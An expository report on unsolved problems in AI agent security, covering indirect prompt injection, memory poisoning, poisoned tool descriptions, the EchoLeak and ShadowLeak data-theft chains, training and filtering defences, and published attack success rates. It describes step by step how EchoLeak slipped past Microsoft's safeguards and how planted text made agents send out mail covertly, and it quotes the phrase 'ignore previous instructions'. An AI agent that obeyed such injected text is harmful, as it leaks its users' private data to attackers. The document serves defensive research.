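# Unsolved problems in securing AI agents: injected instructions, containment, proof of authority and measurement

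## How AI agents are attacked and what remains unsolved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a user's task by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Agents now answer email, search company files, write and run code, and buy things on the web. Most of this work requires an agent to read material from strangers, and the agent acts with its user's access. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to steer it, without stealing a password or exploiting a conventional software bug. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022, and no known defence stops it reliably.

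Agent security here concerns agents that people deploy for harmless purposes and that attackers turn against those people. Criminals who use their own agents to break into other people's systems are a separate subject.

### From request to action

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, offers a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. This software, more commonly called the harness, does everything except the model's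 reasoning, including running the tools, keeping the memory and applying the permissions.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into two kinds by their effect. Retrieval tools fetch information, for instance by searching the web or opening a file. Execution tools change something, for instance by writing a file, sending a message or running a command. An agent that has only retrieval tools can still leak what it fetches, as a later case shows, but one with execution tools can do more harm.

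Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. The model can only produce text, so the harness carries out its tool calls. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then outputs a short text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to list all messages since midnight. The harness recognises the format, sends the request to the mail server under the user's credentials, and adds the messages to the end of the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and this loop continues until it produces an answer for the user instead of another tool call.

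By the second pass, the prompt contains text from people with very different levels of authority, including the developer, the user and someone who sent an email that morning. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that language models process. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said in a talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that nothing reliably enforces a privilege boundary between system prompt, user query and retrieved content. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them more weight, but the labels are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency, not a rule that the software enforces.

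Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and contains, in white text on a white background, a request to collect the user's most sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. (The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same example.) If the model's next output is a summary, no harm follows. If the model instead calls the search tool and then the send tool, the harness carries out both calls, and the mail server receives a valid request under valid credentials. No component has failed in a way that an ordinary test would catch, and the user may read a good summary while copies of the mail go to the outside address.

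This theft requires the assistant to have private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send something out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them blocks this particular attack, and the Forum suggests doing so by limiting the assistant to trusted senders, to part of the inbox, or to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that ignores email from strangers can't help much with enquiries from new customers. Fogel also cautioned that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three properties, so removing one reduces the damage but is not a complete defence.

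### Where hostile text gets in

The hidden request in the inbox is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material the agent will later retrieve, rather than addressing the agent directly. Web pages, shared documents and tool outputs can all carry such instructions. US government writing also uses the term "agent hijacking", which NIST's *Technical Blog* defines as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

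In a direct injection, the hostile text arrives through the user's channel. A user may type it deliberately to get around the developer's rules. Kim and colleagues also count cases where an attacker controls part of an otherwise innocent request, as can happen when a user pastes in text from elsewhere. To defend against direct injection, a developer has to limit what users can make the agent do. In an indirect injection the user is the victim, so stricter checks on the user's identity don't prevent it.

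In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in the notes that many agents keep between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of a long project. The entry can influence tasks that begin weeks later. Sources disagree about how hard this is. Kim and colleagues place memory poisoning among the attacks by an adversary who already has access to the agent's internals, which they consider the strongest and least practical assumption in their scheme. The Frontier Model Forum describes an easier route, in which an ordinary injection passes into memory, spreads to other agents and resurfaces in later decisions after the original source has gone. On that account, an outsider could poison the memory just by sending an email. It seems safer to plan for the Forum's version, since whether an outsider can reach the memory depends on what the agent writes there.

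Compromised tools are harder to classify because they can do two kinds of damage. They can run malicious code, and they can inject instructions into the model's prompt, since their output goes straight into it. Attackers can also inject instructions without changing the tool's code. Kim and colleagues list attacks that put the instructions in a tool's name or description, which tells the model what the tool is for. An agent may inherit such a weakness from a third party's tool without the agent's developer knowing.

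Another attack in their survey uses false data instead of instructions. An attacker can plant a wrong value for a payment, or a malicious software package under a plausible name, which the agent then uses as if it were genuine. This limits how much any fix for injection could achieve. A system with perfect instruction-data separation, which acts on instructions from authorised sources and treats everything else only as information, would still pay the wrong account if it relied on a wrong account number.

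The survey rates agents on seven dimensions that affect their security: trust in inputs, sensitivity of the data they can reach, who decides the workflow, permitted actions, memory, tools and user interface. A plain chatbot ranks lowest on all seven. When designers allow more freedom on any dimension, the agent becomes more useful but also gives an attacker more to exploit. The features that people pay for, such as open web access and lasting memory, rank highest.

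### Why the database remedy does not carry over

This looks like an older security problem, SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years many websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a search box could get the database to execute it, and so read or change all the data. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old, peaked around 2010, and is now rare.

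The remedy was the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it, and supplies the visitor's input separately as values for those gaps. The database engine can never interpret the input as part of the command, whatever it contains, so engineers do not have to recognise hostile input or predict what form it will take next.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and values differently. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and an instruction is only text that tends to make certain continuations likely. The article gives the example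 of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives both the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence as text about what to do with a CV.

Training models to favour the developer's instructions, marking external text as data and scanning for attacks are all, in his account, attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. He recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that can be tricked into acting for someone with fewer privileges. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. If they cannot repair a language model, the sensible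 course is to decide in advance how much harm a confused model could do, and to keep language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also quotes with approval a design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

David C argues cautiously, from how the models work, that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He does not prove that a model could never learn the distinction well enough for practical purposes, or that a different architecture could not build it in. His argument also concerns only the model. Software outside the model can still track where text came from and refuse certain actions, and some researchers put their hopes in that approach. He does establish that nobody should expect the routine adoption of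 a coding practice to eliminate the problem. Even SQL injection, which had a complete remedy available, took a decade of breaches to bring under control.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, chats and files that the employee is allowed to open and adding relevant passages to the prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email from outside the organization could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the steps of the attack from published accounts. Each step depended on trust in something an outsider could influence.

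Microsoft allowed email from outside an organisation into the same prompt as the organisation's internal documents, so an attacker who knew one employee's address could put text beside the firm's project files. The discoverers of the flaw called this a scope violation. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes them as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

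Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injected instructions. The email got past it because it read like a routine business request to a human colleague and contained nothing that looked like an order to a machine.

After the classifier, a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that Copilot produces, but missed a less common one. An answer could therefore contain a link to the attacker's server with confidential data in the address. The user still had to click the link for the attacker to receive the data. Images removed the need for a click, because a chat window loads them automatically and an image's address can also carry data.

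The last barrier was the content security policy, a browser rule that let Copilot's window load images only from approved domains. Those domains included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it, so the request went to Microsoft, whose server forwarded it to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the victim saw at most a broken image and no sign of what had caused it.

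The email's author needed no account or malware, and the employee didn't have to make a mistake, only to ask Copilot an ordinary question later. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files it had fetched. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, and the flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported that no customers were affected.

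Aim Labs claims that EchoLeak, often cited as the first attack of its kind, was the first on a widely used product to need no click and put no restriction on the data stolen. Reddy and Gujral go further and describe earlier injection attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of a data theft technique already seen in a dozen products. In the version he describes, the data leaves when someone clicks a link, so Aim Labs' claim is consistent with his account. His count does cast doubt on Reddy and Gujral's description. EchoLeak is evidence that a careful team could defeat three safeguards in a row in a major commercial product, though it has no known victims.

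A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. Here the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and its employees' browsers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. Again, there were no publicly known victims.

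Neither repair changed how a language model reads text. As far as Reddy and Gujral could establish, Microsoft's changes strip the kinds of link and image used in the attack from incoming mail and let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes block one route for data to leave and limit one route for malicious instructions to enter. It is less certain than their paper suggests which measure would have done most to stop the attack chain. They write that separating outside text from trusted text in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak, but their own table marks that measure as failing against the final theft of data and rates controls on outgoing traffic higher. The table is theoretical, and they ran no experiments.

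### What industry and government list as open

A year after EchoLeak became public, the Frontier Model Forum ended its June 2026 brief with seven open research questions, several of which apply to the email assistant. One is whether the assistant should have permission to send mail all the time or only while a task requires it. The Forum calls the second option adaptive least privilege and notes that it is a poor fit for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, where asking for permission each time defeats the purpose. Another is how a company can monitor a long-running agent, perhaps with several sub-agents, without reading its users' private information. A third is which decisions should go to a human. People who see too many approval requests may start clicking through them, and the Forum worries that a confirmation box can create an illusion of oversight.

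Many agent-security problems still lack standard benchmarks or agreed methods of adversarial testing. The Forum also wants tests of how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks when no attacker is present, since an agent can send the wrong file to the wrong person without being attacked. Existing identity protocols, which handle logging in and granting access, assume predictable software acting for one authenticated party. They suit agents poorly because an agent picks its own next step. The last item is using agents for defence, to find vulnerabilities and investigate incidents.

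The brief is more hopeful about injection than David C. It describes research on the problem as "still maturing", while he doubts that research can produce a cure. They differ less in practice, because the Forum also advises against relying on detection alone and wants limits that no text in the prompt can override.

The US government had put similar questions to the public in January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, requested comments on three classes of risk: attacks on a model through its training data or inputs, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that do damage by pursuing the wrong objective. Among other things, it asked how to constrain an agent's environment, whether operators can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and how to manage an agent's dealings with people and services other than its operator. Comments closed on 9 March.

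*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official summary, appeared in May as NIST AI 800-5. It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents face novel security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help in sharing information, and standards.

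Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) give more detail on that agreement in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a separate digest from the Technology Policy Institute. They count over eighty substantive replies and find a consensus that indirect injection is the top threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one layer of enforcement that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than write a new one. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that current definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while fully authorised, as the email assistant does when it forwards the mail.

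This agreement deserves some weight, but it reflects the opinions of those who chose to write in, and many of them sell the controls they recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam find this commercial interest clearest in the proposals on agent identity, where several firms offered their own designs as the foundation. The firm whose design is adopted would gain a lasting advantage over everyone who has to make their products work with it.

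### Three views of the remedy

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. One view is that developers should keep making models more resistant to injection, mainly through training, and add further safeguards for the attacks that get through. Another is that developers should treat the model as untrusted whatever its training, and put security in controls outside it, such as a component that checks every requested action against a policy. A third view is that injection is a failure of judgement about context. The same instruction can be proper in one setting and an attack in another, so an agent needs to judge which flows of information fit the situation. CNAS's *Agent Security RFI*, the think tank's reply to NIST, touches on this when it argues that organisations must now extend trust from a system's execution to its judgement. The choice between these views depends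 on questions that evidence could at least partly answer: whether a model can learn to keep instructions and data apart, whether designers can limit an agent's access to what its task needs without making it useless, whether containment holds against a capable agent, whether a shop or a bank can check what an agent is allowed to do, and whether several imperfect defences together reduce harm in actual use. Answering the last question also requires knowing what attack tests measure.

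## The case for robust models backed by further safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to resist injected instructions, and add safeguards to catch some of the attacks that get past the training. The best argument for working on the model first comes from the kind of job people give agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) discusses a typical job from AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The user asks the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly.

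The user has left the agent to find out the new rent, so it has to take the figure from a document that someone else wrote and change a payment based on it. If the document also asks for the money to go to a new account, something has to judge whether that request came from the landlord or an attacker. A fixed rule could block all payments to new accounts, but it would also block the payment when the landlord really has changed banks. On this view, only a component that understands both the request and the document has a chance of getting both cases right, and in current agents that component is the model.

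Refusing the task does not solve the problem either, because in an indirect injection the user is innocent and the poisoned document also holds data that the task needs. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against pre-written attacks on AgentDojo. Without any defense, 33% of attacks succeeded and the model finished 44% of tasks. CaMeL, a design that fixes the agent's plan before outside text can influence it, cut successful attacks to 1.7% but also cut finished tasks to 37%. With the researchers' own training method, 0.5% of attacks succeeded and the model finished 58% of tasks. The size of the gap deserves some caution because the researchers were comparing their own method with other people's. Still, the result illustrates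 the Frontier Model Forum's worry that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness.

The developers claim that training can stop most injection attacks with little downside for the user, and that other safeguards can stop some of the rest. They do not claim to stop every attack. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*.

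### Teaching a model whom to obey

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, which ranks the text in a prompt by its source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs and retrieved text. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. They trained a model on prompts with conflicting instructions, using as the target the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

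OpenAI built the hierarchy into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. In tests of the model by He and colleagues, an automated attack that could rewrite its injection up to 248 times per task still hijacked the agent on 37 of 40 tasks.

StruQ, a method from researchers at Berkeley, puts the user's request and untrusted text, such as a retrieved document, in separately labelled messages. The software that assembles the prompt prevents text in one message from being labelled as another. An attacker can still write something that looks like the end of the document and the start of a new request, but can't produce the genuine marker that separates messages. The researchers then fine-tune the model on documents with planted instructions, using the response to the real request as the correct answer.

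*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on a wrong answer as well as a right one. In an example that Chen and colleagues give, the trusted instruction is to provide a recipe for a named dish. The untrusted input reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The desirable response, *y_w*, is an omelette recipe, and the undesirable response, *y_l*, is an answer about yoga. The question is harmless on purpose, because the model should learn to ignore it for where it appears and not for what it asks. With *x* as the whole prompt, training minimises

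$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the frozen copy. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the recipe and cuts the probability of the yoga answer to a tenth. With β at 0.1, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 10), about 0.30, and the loss falls to about 0.55. Nothing in the formula is specific to attacks, and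 the model learns to resist them only because the wrong answer in thousands of such pairs is a response to an injected request.

A model may learn something from the pairs that its trainers didn't intend. SecAlign placed every planted instruction at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B this way and gave it the landlord request, it returned nothing. It had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, and in that prompt the last instruction was the user's. No attacks on this model succeeded on AgentDojo, but it completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded. Before any defensive training, those rates were 59.8% and 14.7%.

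Chen and colleagues also used the model's own earlier answers as training responses, in place of answers from an older model. The trained 70B model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight measures of usefulness. The smaller 8B version may have lost more. In tests by He and colleagues, it completed 30% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the untrained model. It may also be a mistake in principle to train a model to ignore every request in outside text, since some emails contain requests that the user would want the agent to act on.

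### Training against automated attackers

The injections in SecAlign's training set are simple templates. Google and OpenAI also train on attacks that a program devises against the model itself. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one such program, in which an attacking model proposes an injection, receives a score for how close it came to succeeding, and tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini to answer the user's original request in a large set of realistic scenarios containing generated injections, all aimed at sensitive information. The company reported a lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

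Reinforcement learning can train both the attacker and the defender. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the attacking model writes several injections for the same task and earns a reward of 1 for each one that the agent obeys. Training then makes the injections that scored above the group's average more likely. The agent's reward on an attacked task is

$$r = u\,(1 - a)$$

where *u* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence earns zero, just like one that obeys the attacker, so it gains nothing by giving up. That is also a weakness, because a single score for a run of many steps does not tell the agent which mistake it made.

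According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to resist malicious instructions from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI says it also taught the model to recognise injection attempts, as part of an effort to develop judgement that carries over to new situations.

### Safeguards around the model

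Some safeguards, such as spotlighting, change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks untrusted text to keep its origin visible. The simplest form puts delimiters around a retrieved document and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Stronger forms change the text itself, such as by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that an attacker can't end the marked passage early. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

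He and colleagues found that delimiters gave Qwen3-4B little protection. With delimiters, the average success rate of five kinds of pre-written attack fell from 33% to 29%. The success rate of ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers separating chat messages, hardly changed from 46%. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, an even simpler defence, lowered the average to 17%. They tested only the delimiter form, and on small models, so the stronger transformations may do better.

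An injection classifier is a separate model, trained on known attacks, that examines text before the agent acts on it. Other classifiers check the agent's output, or its internal activations while it reads. In the same tests, PromptGuard, a classifier for incoming text, stopped every attack of the plain "ignore previous instructions" kind, but 31% of the attacks that imitated the format of the agent's tools still succeeded. PromptGuard also discards the whole of any document it flags, including the part the user needs, so an attacker who can't steer the agent can still stop it from doing its work. The share of tasks finished under attack fell from 44% to 26%. Microsoft's classifier made the opposite mistake in EchoLeak and let through a hostile email that read like ordinary business.

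Checks on outgoing links act after an injection has worked, and aim to stop the agent from opening web addresses that carry stolen data, the route used in ShadowLeak. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop an agent from automatically fetching any address that is not already publicly indexed. An address that contains the contents of somebody's inbox will not be in a public index, so the request fails however the attacker worded the injection. This would have obstructed the visit to the attacker's server in ShadowLeak, but it does not stop an agent with email access from sending the data in a message.

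ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that a well-trained model, combined with classifiers on its activations and the Auto Mode of the company's coding tool, reduces the success rate of injection to about zero. Whether combined safeguards work this well outside the developer's own tests is still disputed.

### The rates that developers report

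Developers now publish injection results when they release a model, mostly in documents called system cards. The success rates mean little without the test conditions. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in The Decoder, reported that a strong attack from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Later cards use a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) includes Anthropic's results on it, and VentureBeat has covered Anthropic's tests of coding and screen-control agents. A dash in the table means that the cited account does not specify the condition.

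| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | – | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 / 200 | Off | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
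| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | – | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | – | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | – | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 15 | – | 20.0% | Schneier |
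| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, in OpenAI's card | 15 | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, in OpenAI's card | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | – | – | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The best evidence of progress comes from comparing successive models on the same test. The attack success rate at 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and by more than two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell to about an eighteenth. The browser results also improved sharply. VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent at a rate of about 31% with Opus 4.8, before safeguards were applied. That rate was given without a number of attempts, so the size of the drop to 0% with Opus 5 is uncertain.

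Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, for the same number of attempts on what both describe as Gray Swan's benchmark. The companies apparently used different selections of attacks, since OpenAI reports 1,810 and TechFeed gives 1,130 for Anthropic's version. The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on and gives no separate rate for the model alone, so its result supports combining training with safeguards more than it supports training itself.

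Results from one company can also be misleading. In coding, 7% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, a few months after Opus 4.6 had withstood 200 attempts. A stronger attacker in the later test is the more likely explanation, though a weaker model would give the same result. For the browser version of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% against an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. But that rate is a share of all attacks, which can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

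On the older Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reported rates of up to 92% for a group of models that included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. On the newer one, Schneier reports a rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result among the non-Anthropic models compared. SecurityBrief quotes Google's white paper on Gemini as saying that baseline defences did well against basic attacks, and reports that they were less successful against adaptive ones, which counts against simple safeguards.

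### Whether training teaches only known attacks

Training may teach a model to resist only the attacks in its training set or similar ones. The published rates do little to rule this out. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's version of the benchmark came from Gray Swan's contests earlier in 2026, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. OpenAI used GPT-Red both in training and in its internal test. In its jailbreak tests, where the user tries to get round the rules, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It describes no such precaution for injection. In separate work, researchers tailored attacks to each of twelve defences, some of which relied on training, and broke most of them.

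However, models can learn resistance that extends beyond their training examples. Chen and colleagues trained models only on generic questions and answers, with injections as plain as the one about yoga, and the models resisted attacks on agents that used tools and browsed the web. When an optimiser tuned attack strings against them, the models also held up better than the original SecAlign did.

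He and colleagues tested the objection in November 2026 by asking whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training material. They used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked the same small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded on 27% and 25% respectively. The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two versions, one fine-tuned to copy correct behaviour and the other trained by reinforcement learning.

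They tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, against three attacks not used in the training. One was ChatInject, and the other two were automated searches that could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The table shows the highest of the three success rates for each agent. Its last column is for a third collection, which the researchers made with their own generator.

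| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summed this up as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on a larger set of attacks. That holds in three out of four cases when PISmith's set is compared with RL-Hammer's, but it does not mean that training left an agent easier to hijack than no training would have. With only 40 tasks, the evidence is also weaker than "three out of four" suggests. The one large gap is for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which was hijacked on 19 tasks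 after training on PISmith's set and 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other two cases in which PISmith's set did worse differ by one task and two tasks, and the exception differs by one. As Zorz points out, the researchers also chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates overstate what an average task would show.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most resistant agent in every row, so more attacks do not necessarily make training worse.

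He and colleagues think variety makes the difference. If an attack generator is rewarded for every success, its training doesn't push it to find a second trick once one works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these operate on the wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its variety measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

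To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out names and account numbers. One common strategy is to say that the user's task is finished and new instructions apply. Another is to present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list. The researchers reduced these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies and had a model score how well that set accounted for attacks from ChatInject, which neither generator had seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first few rounds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. The researchers have not checked this scoring against human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference in resistance.

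Their remedy changes the training of both attacker and defender. The attack generator earns an additional reward of

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = a\,(1 - E)$$

where *a* is again 1 if the attack succeeds and *E* is the score for how well the strategies already found explain it. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing, and so does a novel attack that fails. The researchers update the set of known strategies as they go, so that the generator cannot live off one discovery.

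Before each action, the agent learns to check whether the text it has just read contains any instruction and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It may use facts from outside text to pursue that goal but may not take new goals from it, so in the landlord example it can use the new rent from the notice but can't make an unrelated transfer on the notice's instructions. The researchers also score each word fragment the agent produces by comparing its probability under a hint to ignore the injection with its probability under a hint to obey it. This gives the agent feedback on individual steps, whereas the plain reward is a single score for the whole run.

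Conventional training on the same attacks made the agents less useful. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 15%, so part of that agent's resistance may come from doing very little. After the full PIPETTE training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41%, and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, up from 62%.

PIPETTE also made larger models more resistant to the two search attacks. Before training, the stronger search hijacked Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of the 40 tasks and GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5%. After training, those rates fell to 5% and 10%. However, training also reduced the share of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B finished during these attacks, from 97.5% to 90%.

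These results weaken the claim that training can teach a model to resist only known attacks, because the agents resisted attacks that were absent from their training. They also show that the number of attacks a developer has trained against is a poor guide to how resistant its model is. But the searches used a small 4B model to write the injections and gave it no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so the attacks were weaker than those of someone who studies the defence. The researchers also ran only one round, in which the generator targeted the original model and never the hardened agent. They acknowledge that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that the training introduces, and leave further rounds to future work.

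## The case for treating the model as untrusted

Tests can only measure a model's resistance to attacks that somebody has thought of. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, therefore argues that developers should assume an attacker can compromise the model, and should enforce security at the point where the agent acts.

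An operating system already treats programs as untrusted. It blocks a program from reading another user's files whether or not the program is malicious, and the researchers want the software around a model to restrict the model's tool calls in the same way. They accept that better training reduces the number of bad requests, but they don't want any security guarantee to depend on it.

Their evidence against relying on the model is mostly historical. Attackers repeatedly broke the defences that researchers built into image classifiers, and have since broken those built into language models. From this record they conjecture that a persistent attacker will always get past a model's own attempts to separate instructions from data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by largely the same group, argues that if a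 model acting as a security check refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows.

### The principles behind the position

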